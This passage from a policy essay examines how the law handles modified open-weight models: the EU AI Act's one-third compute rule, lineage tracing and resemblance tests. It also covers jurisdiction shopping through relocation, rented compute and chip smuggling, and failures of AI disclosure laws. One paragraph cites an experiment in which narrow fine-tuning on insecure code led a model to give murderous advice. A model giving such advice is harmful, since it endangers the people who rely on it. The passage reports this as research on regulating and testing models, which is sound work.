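Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it and pass on the result. Suppose the hospital that fine-tuned Alder's fictional model, Heron, on its discharge letters publishes its version online. A start-up *merges* this version with another hospital's by averaging the two sets of weights into one model. A volunteer compresses the merged model to fit on a desktop computer. A software company then renames it Plover and sells it to clinics. If Plover gives a clinic dangerous advice, an official will want to know whether it is still the model that Alder registered and, if not, who is responsible for it.

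Inspecting the models can't settle whether Plover is still Heron. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, concludes that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. It compares the problem to the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owner has replaced every part. Lawmakers therefore have to decide what counts as a new model.

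### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examines the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public store of AI models. Developers there can state which model they started from, and the paper uses these statements to draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were compressed copies and 5 were fine-tuned versions. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children of their own.

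Only a small share of downloads comes from chains as long as Plover's. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 percent of downloads on the site went to models that developers had derived in two or more rounds. A register of original models and those derived directly from them would probably cover most of what people download, though downloads are a poor guide to use. It would still need an enormous number of entries.

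A model's licence terms often change when someone modifies the model. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 parents and children and found that 15 percent of the children had a different licence from their parents, usually a less restrictive one. The licence for the Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the licence, and it forbids some uses, such as sexual chatbots. Developers who replaced it most often chose the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which restricts what people use the model for. Some of them may have broken the original agreement by doing so. If Alder's licence barred the use of Heron for medical advice, a clinic that bought Plover might never see the condition.

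Descriptions also get shorter as models are modified. About two-thirds of the models had a *model card*, a page on which the developer describes the model, and half of these cards had fewer than about 240 words. A child's card was on average half as long as its parent's. About 30 percent of derivatives had cards whose wording indicated that software had written them. The stated task differed between parent and child in 23 percent of cases, so an official couldn't safely fill in a missing entry for Plover by copying Heron's.

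These family trees include only the parents that developers chose to declare. A model with an undeclared parent looks like an original.

### A coding model with an unnamed parent

Cursor, which makes AI software for programmers, launched its Composer 2 model without disclosing that it was based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed the model's origin in March 2026. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees who examined the model with the discovery, while eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits users who spotted references to Kimi. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said that about a quarter of the compute used for the final model went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training.

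Cursor used Kimi under a commercial licence through another company, so its failure was not disclosing this. It may have wanted to look independent, since it competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while relying on their models. Outsiders found that Kimi was the parent model without an official register, but Composer 2 was a prominent product with many technically skilled users. Plover's clinics would be less likely to notice an undisclosed parent model.

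### The one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on a model's *provider*, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. The act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) answers that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, it uses compute:

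$$C_{\text{change}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

For a model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP, the line is about $3.3\times10^{24}$. Heron took $3.6\times10^{25}$ FLOP, so its line is $1.2\times10^{25}$. To reach it, the hospital would have to train Heron on about 5 trillion tokens, a third of the number Alder used. Suppose it has 20,000 discharge letters of 1,000 tokens each and trains on all of them three times, which makes 60 million tokens. The compute is then

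$$6\times(4\times10^{11})\times(6\times10^{7}) \approx 1.4\times10^{20}\ \text{FLOP},$$

about 80,000 times too little. The table applies the rule to every step between Heron and Plover.

| Step | Extra training compute | Over the line? | What might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | $1.4\times10^{20}$ FLOP | No | Abilities, style and refusals |
| Merging | None | No | Abilities and refusals |
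| Compression | None | No | Quality, usually for the worse |
| Renaming | None | No | Nothing but the name |

On compute alone, nobody after Alder becomes a provider. This is largely deliberate. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can build on existing models without heavy duties. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify now, but more to qualify as developers use more compute for them. It set the threshold relative to the original model's training compute because training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model.

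If Kimi accounted for a quarter of Composer 2's compute, as Cursor's own figures indicate, Cursor used three times as much compute to modify Kimi as had been used to train it, which is nine times the threshold. Cursor could still argue that a coding model isn't general-purpose. The Commission's consultation draft treated models that can only write code as too narrow to qualify. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, object that code runs everything from trading systems to medical devices. Even if Cursor counted as a provider, its users might not have learned that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, because the required documentation goes to the AI Office on request and to companies that build the model into their own products.

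A modifier who doesn't know how much compute the original model took, and can't estimate it, uses a substitute threshold, which for the most powerful models is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP. If Alder kept Heron's total secret, the hospital's threshold would fall from $1.2\times10^{25}$ to $3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP. No such threshold applies to Alder. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that later training by the original provider never creates a new model, so Alder could retrain Heron far more heavily than any hospital without it counting as a new model.

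Companies could also stay under the rule's threshold by dividing the work. Three companies that each added 30 percent of Heron's original compute would together add 90 percent, but none would exceed the threshold individually. If a second company trains a model of $9\times10^{24}$ FLOP with $2\times10^{24}$ more, the total passes the EU's $10^{25}$ threshold, but the addition is only 22 percent of the original compute. The consultation draft had a separate test for this case, which made the company that took the combined total past $10^{25}$ a provider. Hacker and Holweg welcomed the test as a way to stop companies from splitting up development to avoid the rules. The final guidelines' section on modifiers omits the test.

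### Who answers for Plover?

The compute test is only an indicator, and the guidelines aren't binding. A court could decide that Plover's seller is a provider for another reason, such as its role in putting the model on the market. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds support in the act for the view that placing a modified model on the market may be enough to make a company its provider. Hacker and Holweg think that a company should become a provider if it puts its own name or trademark on someone else's model, as already happens with high-risk systems, but not if it uses an invented name such as "UnicornGPT". By that reasoning, the seller might avoid responsibility by calling the model Plover and keeping the company's name off it.

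Companies have already had to guess whether modifying a model makes them a model provider. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that sold chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4 under a new name. The company had changed only the chatbots' instructions and the documents they could consult. It concluded that it was not a model provider, but decided to keep technical records anyway.

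A different rule applies if someone builds the model into a system that the act classes as high-risk, such as one that screens job applicants. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that anyone who substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider, however little compute the change took. Retraining doesn't count as a substantial modification if the original provider planned for it in the first assessment. This rule is tied more closely to how the system is used, but an amendment in 2026 postponed the related accuracy requirements until at least December 2027.

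### Small changes with large effects

Compute measures how much training someone did, but a model's safety can depend more on what the training was about. In the insecure-code experiment that Hadfield cites, narrow fine-tuning led a model to give murderous advice on an unrelated subject. Doing the same to Heron with 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take about $7\times10^{18}$ FLOP, less than a millionth of the amount that would make someone a provider.

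Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third line and add a *consequence scan*. Whoever modifies a model would list what could go wrong, how badly and how often, and would become a provider if the list included a major risk. Fine-tuning on ordinary industrial data would usually pass the scan, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not. The scan would catch people who can see that their data are dangerous, but it would work less well for surprises like the murderous advice, which hardly anyone would have predicted from a file of bad code.

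Testing the modified model is a more direct check. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose scoring the original and the altered version on several broad abilities and adding up the differences:

$$d = \sum_i |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|,$$

where $C_{o,i}$ is the original's score on ability $i$ and $C_{a,i}$ is the altered version's. If $d$ passed some limit, the law would treat the altered version as new. They leave the limit to policymakers.

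But a model can keep all its abilities and become more willing to misuse them, in which case $d$ would be close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding measures of a model's tendencies in future work. For a regulator worried about safety, those measures seem more urgent than the ability scores, because removing a model's refusals is cheap and doesn't have to make it more capable.

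### Records, buyers and resemblance

Officials could try to trace Plover to Heron through records, through buyers or by comparing the models. Hacker and Holweg suggest a database of general-purpose models and their modifications. Each entry would need to name the parent model, or both parents if two models were merged, along with the change and the person responsible. If developers also kept a working copy of each version, investigators could ask each one the clinic's question. If Heron gives the same dangerous answer, the fault probably began with Alder. If the answer first appears in the hospital's version, the hospital's training is the more likely cause.

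Such records are only as reliable as the declarations in them, as Cursor's omission illustrates. Checks by buyers, which Hadfield proposes for registered models, would pressure sellers to declare something, but the clinic couldn't tell whether Plover's entry named the right parent. Comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file, would identify an exact copy of Heron. It wouldn't link Plover to Heron, because any change to the weights changes the code.

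The parent's name also matters if the government suspends Heron's registration. Officials would have to decide whether to suspend its descendants too, although some of them may no longer have the fault. If the register didn't list each model's parent, officials couldn't use it to find which models to examine.

If the seller denies that Plover comes from Heron, officials can look for a resemblance in the answers. Unrelated models should make different mistakes. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend a measure by Goel and colleagues that compares how often two models agree, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often they would agree by chance, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

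$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose Heron and Plover each answer 80 percent of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right 64 percent of the time and both would make the same mistake about 1.3 percent of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.653. $\kappa$ is then 0.86 if they actually agree on 95 percent of the questions, and 0.13 if they agree on 70 percent.

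A high score is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove descent. Two models that learned from the same text may share mistakes, and a model trained on Heron's answers could resemble it without containing any of its weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose the measure for cases where the parent is already known. Before using it to find an unknown parent, a regulator would have to learn how often it misses real descendants and how often it flags unrelated models.

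Resemblance tests are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching every model, even when their error rate is low. A test might find 90 percent of Heron's descendants and wrongly flag one unrelated model in a thousand. If 100 undeclared descendants were hidden among 1.86 million models, the test would flag 90 of them along with about 1,860 unrelated models, so fewer than 5 percent of the flagged models would come from Heron. But if a customer's complaint had already led officials to think there was an even chance that Plover came from Heron, a positive result from the same test would raise that probability to more than 99 percent.

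Officials also need access to the model. Anyone can examine a model whose weights are public, but a seller that only hosts Plover may hide the probabilities behind its answers, which makes the comparison less informative. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* reports that a full audit takes only minutes to hours of compute for the kind of fine-tuning it studied, so access matters more than compute.

### Thousands of small developers

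The case for regulating people who modify models is that otherwise nobody may be responsible for their changes. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model into a chatbot that produces hate speech. The original developer didn't make the change and may not know about it. If the organisation doesn't count as a provider, nobody has to test the chatbot for the risks the act is meant to control.

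But the original developer can often prevent a problem more easily than everyone who builds on its model. Hacker and Holweg themselves make this argument for regulating the original developer, since one company can then act instead of a thousand. Williams and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, would start with duties for original developers and voluntary guidance for everyone else before regulating modifiers directly. That would spare a hospital or a volunteer much of the work, but Alder can't test for a change someone makes after downloading Heron.

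For most models, the EU requires a modifier who becomes a provider to document only the change and the new training data, which Endal and colleagues consider manageable. The duties are much heavier for models in the most powerful class, such as Heron, because the modifier must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Uncertainty adds to the burden. Modifiers often can't get the information they need from the original developer, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of global revenue. Unique AI, a Swiss company that sells AI agents to banks, paid for a legal opinion on its role even though it doesn't alter the underlying models.

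Heavy duties would also give people a reason to avoid regulators' notice. Hacker and Holweg expect companies to arrange their work and contracts so that they don't count as providers, and advise them to do so. A hobbyist who compresses models could stop publishing them or publish them anonymously. To limit the burden, Hacker and Holweg propose simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies, which would remain liable for harm.

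A reasonable compromise would be to require a short declaration for every published derivative and testing only for the riskier ones. The declaration could take almost no effort, because fine-tuning software already writes many model cards and could also record the parent model, the date and the type of change automatically. Developers who wanted to hide a model's origin could delete the record, but officials would still have fewer unexplained models to investigate.

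## What happens when AI work moves to another jurisdiction?

A developer that dislikes one country's rules can sometimes do the same work in another. *Jurisdiction shopping* means choosing to locate a company, a computation or a release in a place because the authorities there demand or see less. Few good measurements of it exist for AI. Economists have measured it much better for bank deposits, because central banks collect figures on how much money foreigners keep in each country.

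### Deposits that moved to other havens

French banks report the interest earned by French residents to the tax office, but Swiss banks had no duty to do so. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to share bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, and the G20 declared the era of bank secrecy over.

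Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, tested that claim with confidential figures on deposits in 13 havens, quarter by quarter from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. The figures showed, for example, how much French residents held in Switzerland. With $D_{ijq}$ as the deposits that residents of country $i$ held in haven $j$ in quarter $q$, they estimated

$$\log D_{ijq} = \alpha + \beta S_{ijq} + \gamma_{ij} + \theta_q + \varepsilon_{ijq},$$

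where $S_{ijq}$ is 1 if the two had a treaty and 0 if they didn't. The term $\gamma_{ij}$ allows for lasting features of each pair, such as distance, and $\theta_q$ allows for events that affected all deposits in a quarter, such as the financial crisis. What remains is random variation, $\varepsilon_{ijq}$, and the effect of a treaty, $\beta$. This came to −0.1156, a fall of about 11 percent. Evaders probably owned only about half of the deposits, so their own deposits would have fallen by roughly 22 percent.

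The money seems to have moved to other havens instead of returning home. Each additional treaty that a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2 percent in the havens with which it had no treaty. Total deposits in havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Deposits grew by 60 percent in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the required standard, and fell by 15 percent in Guernsey, which signed 19. In one case that became public, a wealth manager advised one of France's richest people to move $160 million out of Switzerland to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France.

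The treaties didn't threaten deposits that banks held with each other, and those deposits hardly changed, so a general decline in the havens that signed is unlikely to explain the fall in other deposits. The evidence that treaties reduced deposits is stronger than the evidence about where the money went. When Johannesen and Zucman allowed for everything that changed from year to year in each country and each haven, they still found the fall but could no longer detect the shift.

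The treaties were weak because officials could request information only about a particular taxpayer whom they already had grounds to suspect. The United States made 894 requests under more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. The target of 12 treaties also encouraged havens to make up the number by signing with each other. Almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with other havens, which did nothing to help the countries losing tax.

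### What automatic reporting changed

In 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a standard for sharing bank account information between governments without any need for suspicion. Banks in each participating country report foreigners' accounts to that country's government, which sends the information to the account owners' governments every year. By November 2019, 107 countries had signed up.

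Using data that separated households from companies, Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz (2021) found in *Automatic for the (tax) people* that automatic exchange reduced households' deposits in havens by 28.5 percent, or about $70 billion of the $245 billion in the havens they studied. The reduction lasted at least until the end of 2019, whereas the effect of the earlier treaties had faded.

Some money still moved out of view. Each additional agreement a country made raised its households' deposits by 3.1 percent in havens that hadn't joined. Deposits that financial companies in one haven held in another also rose, and Bénétrix and colleagues suspect that evaders were using more elaborate networks of shell companies to hide who owned the money.

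The most important country outside the system was the United States. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard*, found that deposits in havens fell by 11.9 percent after the havens adopted the standard. Deposits in the United States rose by 10.9 percent, or about $60 billion, relative to those in other non-haven countries. The data don't follow individual deposits, so some of the American increase may have come from somewhere other than the havens. The United States already had its own law requiring foreign banks to report on American customers, so it could learn about its taxpayers' accounts abroad without joining a system that would have told other governments about their own taxpayers' accounts in the United States.

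### A company that left China

AI work is harder to move than a bank deposit, but there are more ways to move it. A company can change its home country, rent computers abroad, obtain chips that its own country can't legally import, or keep a product out of a strict market.

Manus, a maker of AI agents, began in Beijing in 2022. It closed its Chinese offices in July 2025, moved to Singapore and re-incorporated its parent company there (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). The move let it avoid US limits on investing in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. Manus built its agents on Western companies' models, so it had no large training cluster to leave behind. Fintech News Singapore describes the move as part of a trend among Chinese AI start-ups, which go to Singapore for capital and customers and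 to operate outside China's domestic rules.

In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus for about $2 billion and said no Chinese ownership would continue. Zhang (2026), writing in The Diplomat, called Manus's preparations an "identity reconstruction" meant to make it look stateless. China's commerce ministry investigated anyway. By March 2026 about 100 Manus employees were working in Meta's Singapore offices, but in April China's planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the companies to withdraw. In August Manus said it would become independent again and delete some users' data, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026).

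Manus moved openly, so China's difficulty was authority rather than legibility. Officials knew where the company had gone and still had enough influence over it to undo a finished deal. The case shows that a government may keep power over a company that relocates, though one case doesn't show that officials could do the same to every company that leaves.

### Renting chips abroad

The United States bars the export of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but until November 2026 it generally let Chinese companies use them in other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that Alibaba and ByteDance had used data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models, and that Tencent had agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. A B200 does a little over twice as many operations a second as an H100. If the chips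 averaged a third of their top speed, Tencent could pass California's training-compute threshold in under two months without bringing any of them into China.

These arrangements were lawful and not especially secret. TechSpot quotes a data centre executive in Singapore who called them "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers that wanted the best hardware and wanted to comply with export rules. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, explains that renting was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. It was sometimes hard to judge whether a company met this condition. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and others, had reportedly borrowed money from Alibaba with its Malaysian business as collateral, and most of its directors were reportedly based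 in China.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop restricted users from renting computing power they aren't allowed to buy, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Four days earlier, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) described companies hurrying to reserve capacity while Congress considered a similar ban. It is too early to tell how much the rule will change, but the market it has to cover is large. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent.

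### How many chips do smugglers move?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers obtained fewer, about 460,000, legally from foreign suppliers. None of these figures include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

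Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing from lawful supply chains, then corrected for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It also estimated how much Chinese resellers sell, which gave about 700,000. The two figures roughly agree, but both are uncertain and they draw on some of the same cases.

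The largest unknown is the share of smuggled chips that investigators detect. Dividing the number of detected chips by that share gives the total. If 150,000 of the reported chips really reached China, the total is about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, 600,000 at 25 percent and 1.5 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI considers all three rates possible. It based its middle value of 25 percent partly on detection rates for tax evasion, because there is no direct evidence for chips.

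Earlier estimates have similarly wide ranges. Researchers at CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs records can differ for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is worth investigating.

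Prosecutors have begun to bring large cases. In March 2026 the US government charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion. The indictment specifies that $510 million worth reached China. Grunewald points out that the Bangkok company that reportedly received the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity to run them, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. In Singapore, the head of the cloud company Aperia is charged with running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty.

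Megaspeed's case is less clear. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and when Nvidia audited it at the US government's request, about 50,000 were missing. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Whether Megaspeed smuggled chips matters for estimates of total smuggling, because it accounts for almost 40 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled none.

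On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time Huang had acknowledged smuggling to China, after years of saying there was no evidence of it. His admission doesn't help determine whether the number of smuggled chips is closer to 290,000 or 1.6 million.

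Enforcers have been short of money as well as information. CNAS (2025) found that the US export-control agency's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms, even after the agency took on many more duties in 2022. The Thai example suggests that comparing the chips a buyer orders with the electricity available to run them would be a fairly cheap check. Location checks on chips would help with those that have already left the seller.

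### Products kept out of Europe

In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-capable Llama model in the European Union because it found the regulatory environment there unpredictable. When it published such models that September, the licence gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, although Europeans could still use other companies' products built on the models. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would withhold Apple Intelligence features from the EU, but released them there the following year.

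A company that withholds a product from a market is obeying the law, and does so openly. But officials there lose some ability to examine the product, because their right to demand documents about a model often depends on the developer selling it in their market. Withholding the product may also be a bargaining tactic, so the company's stated reason is weak evidence of how burdensome the rules would have been.

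### Do AI rules cause the moves?

Only some of these moves were responses to rules about AI, and none was an attempt to escape a safety-disclosure law like California's. Meta's dispute with European authorities in 2024 was mainly over data protection, and Apple blamed competition law. Manus wanted foreign capital and had to deal with investment rules to get it.

Export controls have a much clearer effect. Nobody would need to smuggle a chip they could buy legally, and Epoch AI cites a report that more than $1 billion of chips reached China illegally in the three months after the United States restricted another chip model in April 2025. The causes are mixed for rented compute. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Some of that investment would presumably happen without export controls, since power, land and local customers also matter,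 but the Carnegie Endowment expects much of the region's computing to serve Chinese customers.

Disclosure laws probably give people less reason to move than taxes or export controls do. A wealthy person could avoid a large tax bill by moving a deposit, while a frontier developer that left California would save only the cost of some reports and would have to relocate or lose many of its staff. An economist could adapt Johannesen and Zucman's method to find out whether any developers leave for this reason. They checked their result against deposits between banks, which the treaties didn't threaten. The economist could likewise compare developers just above a law's threshold with similar ones just below it. If only the larger ones left, the law would be a likely cause. But there are so few frontier developers that the comparison might show nothing for years.

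The right response also depends on whether the people who move are hiding. Having a foreign bank account is legal, but failing to declare it is an offence. Similarly, Tencent's Japanese contract was a lawful choice that reporters could describe and legislators could decide to forbid. A smuggled server is hidden from the start, so changing the law doesn't help officials find it. At the hearing on 3 December, the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, grouped smuggling, intermediaries and remote access as ways to "evade or outright violate" export controls (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But renting needed a new rule, while smuggling was already illegal and needs investigators.

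### Rules that follow the customer

Governments have three main ways to respond without persuading companies to return. They can attach obligations to sales in their market, share reports with other governments, or agree on similar laws. The table gives a rough judgement of what each would cover.

| What moves | Market-access rules | Automatic sharing of reports | Matching US state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
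| The company | Yes, if it still sells in the market | Yes, if its new home takes part | Only moves between those states |
| Rented compute | Only the finished model, if the developer sells it there | Yes, if the host country takes part and knows the real customer | Only if the developer still operates in one of the states |
| Smuggled chips | No | Leads, from records that don't match | No |
| A withheld release | No, and they may cause it | Only what the developer's home government knows | Less reason to avoid one of the states |

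The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is. If Alder, the invented developer, moves to Singapore and trains Heron on rented machines in Malaysia, it still has the same duties under the Act when it sells access to a hospital in Lyon. Tying rules to the market where a model is sold is therefore the best remedy when a company relocates but keeps its customers.

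A country's remedy depends on how much its market is worth to the company. If obeying the country's rules costs Alder $5 million a year and its sales there bring in $50 million of profit, it will stay. It will leave a country where it makes only $3 million, unless that country accepts reports Alder has already written for a larger market. Small countries therefore gain from copying the reporting forms of large ones.

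Market-access rules can also miss models without customers, such as the research prototype mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Open weights cause a related problem, because a licence can exclude Europeans, as Meta's did, but can't keep a downloaded file from crossing a border.

### Sharing reports between governments

The banking studies suggest that a treaty requiring automatic reports would achieve much more than one that only lets officials ask about a named company. For AI, cloud companies could tell their own government about their largest foreign customers, and the government could pass the information to the customers' home countries. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud companies would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and send a warning as the total approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

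Sharing the totals would matter because a customer can divide its work among countries. If Alder rented enough chips for $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP in each of three countries, each government would see a project well below the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$. Together they would see $1.2\times10^{25}$. (The three totals might also belong to three separate models, so the sum would be a reason to ask Alder about it and not proof of a violation.)

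An agreement on compute could work with fewer members than one on banking, because a large training run can go only where there are thousands of chips and the power to run them, while a deposit can go to any of the 52 tax havens Johannesen and Zucman counted. But a single large country outside the agreement could attract a lot of the work, as the United States attracted deposits. Johannesen and Zucman favour one agreement that covers everyone at once, because when countries sign one at a time, money can move to those that haven't signed. In support of this, Bénétrix and colleagues found that where automatic exchange was already in force, each further agreement with another haven reduced household deposits by another 1.7 percent.

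Shell companies would be as much of a problem for tracking compute as they are for tracking bank deposits. Almost a quarter of all deposits in tax havens officially belonged to residents of other havens, largely because evaders put companies' names on their accounts. A cloud company would therefore have to find out and report who controls the customer, not just the name on the contract. Rivalry between governments is another obstacle. China has little reason to help enforce American export controls, and reselling the restricted chips isn't illegal there. Trade statistics are less affected by this rivalry because governments already publish them for other purposes.

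### Matching laws across US states

California, New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws for frontier developers, so a developer gains little by moving from one of these states to another. Developers can also use one safety plan for all three. Other states could still attract developers by promising to impose no requirements, but moving would help a developer less if it kept operating in New York, where the law covers deploying a model as well as developing one.

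Similar laws can achieve little if they require little, as the G20's target of 12 treaties showed. Tax havens met the target, but the treaties were so weak that most of the money was left untouched. If states copy one another's definitions, they also copy the omissions, such as the one that left the attack on Hugging Face outside California's reporting rules. A state that required reports of near misses would differ from its neighbours, but its officials would learn things that the others didn't, and a developer would find it hard to justify reporting a near miss to one state and withholding it from the rest.

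## Why does required disclosure often fail to inform?

Officials may learn little from a law that requires organisations to report what they do. Some organisations decide that the law doesn't cover them, and others are covered but don't file. Some reports leave out what matters, and sometimes so many arrive that investigators can't find the important ones. Distinguishing these four failures matters because a remedy for one can make another worse.

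### A missing notice in New York

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144 covers programs that score, rank or sort job applicants. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the program.

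The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, the rate at which the program selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If the program sends 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women to an interview, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination and justifies a closer look.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The study couldn't show that any particular employer had broken the law, although these low numbers look like widespread lawbreaking.

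The difficulty comes from how the city defined the software. The law applies only if an employer relies on the program's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two banks use the same program to score applicants. One rejects everybody who scores below 60, while the other has its recruiters give the score the same weight as experience and references. Only the first bank has to publish an audit. If neither publishes one, an applicant can't tell from their websites which bank has broken the law. The applicant would need to know how each bank uses the score.

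The study calls this situation *null compliance* and lists seven possible reasons for a missing document. The last column of the table is a rough interpretation of the law.

| Why nobody can find a report or notice | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such program | No |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its program |
| It has decided that its program is exempt | Only if it is wrong |
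| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the program |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice goes |
| It put the document somewhere obscure | Possibly, since the summary must be conspicuous |

Researchers therefore can't calculate a compliance rate. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. If only those 14 used covered programs, compliance was perfect. If 140 did, it was 10 percent. When Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf, 26 replied and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them. (One employer had published an audit along with a long disclaimer saying that its program wasn't covered.)

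The published audits may also overrepresent good results. Only 9 of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the programs on the market, if not most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results because, although the law sets no minimum ratio, publishing a low one could help somebody sue for discrimination. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more.

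The city's enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective". The city waited for complaints, but applicants usually can't tell whether they have grounds to complain. Those who tried would often have failed, since 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency.

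The agency reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. Even a perfect review would have missed the employers that mattered most, which were those that had published no audit.

### Government departments that filed late

Deciding who is covered should be easier when the government is reporting on itself. In November 2021, the United Kingdom introduced a standard form for public bodies to describe the algorithms they use, such as those that help decide who gets a benefit. The form was voluntary at first, and hardly any public bodies used it. The government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the government's Data in government blog, counted 59 published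 records in May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old.

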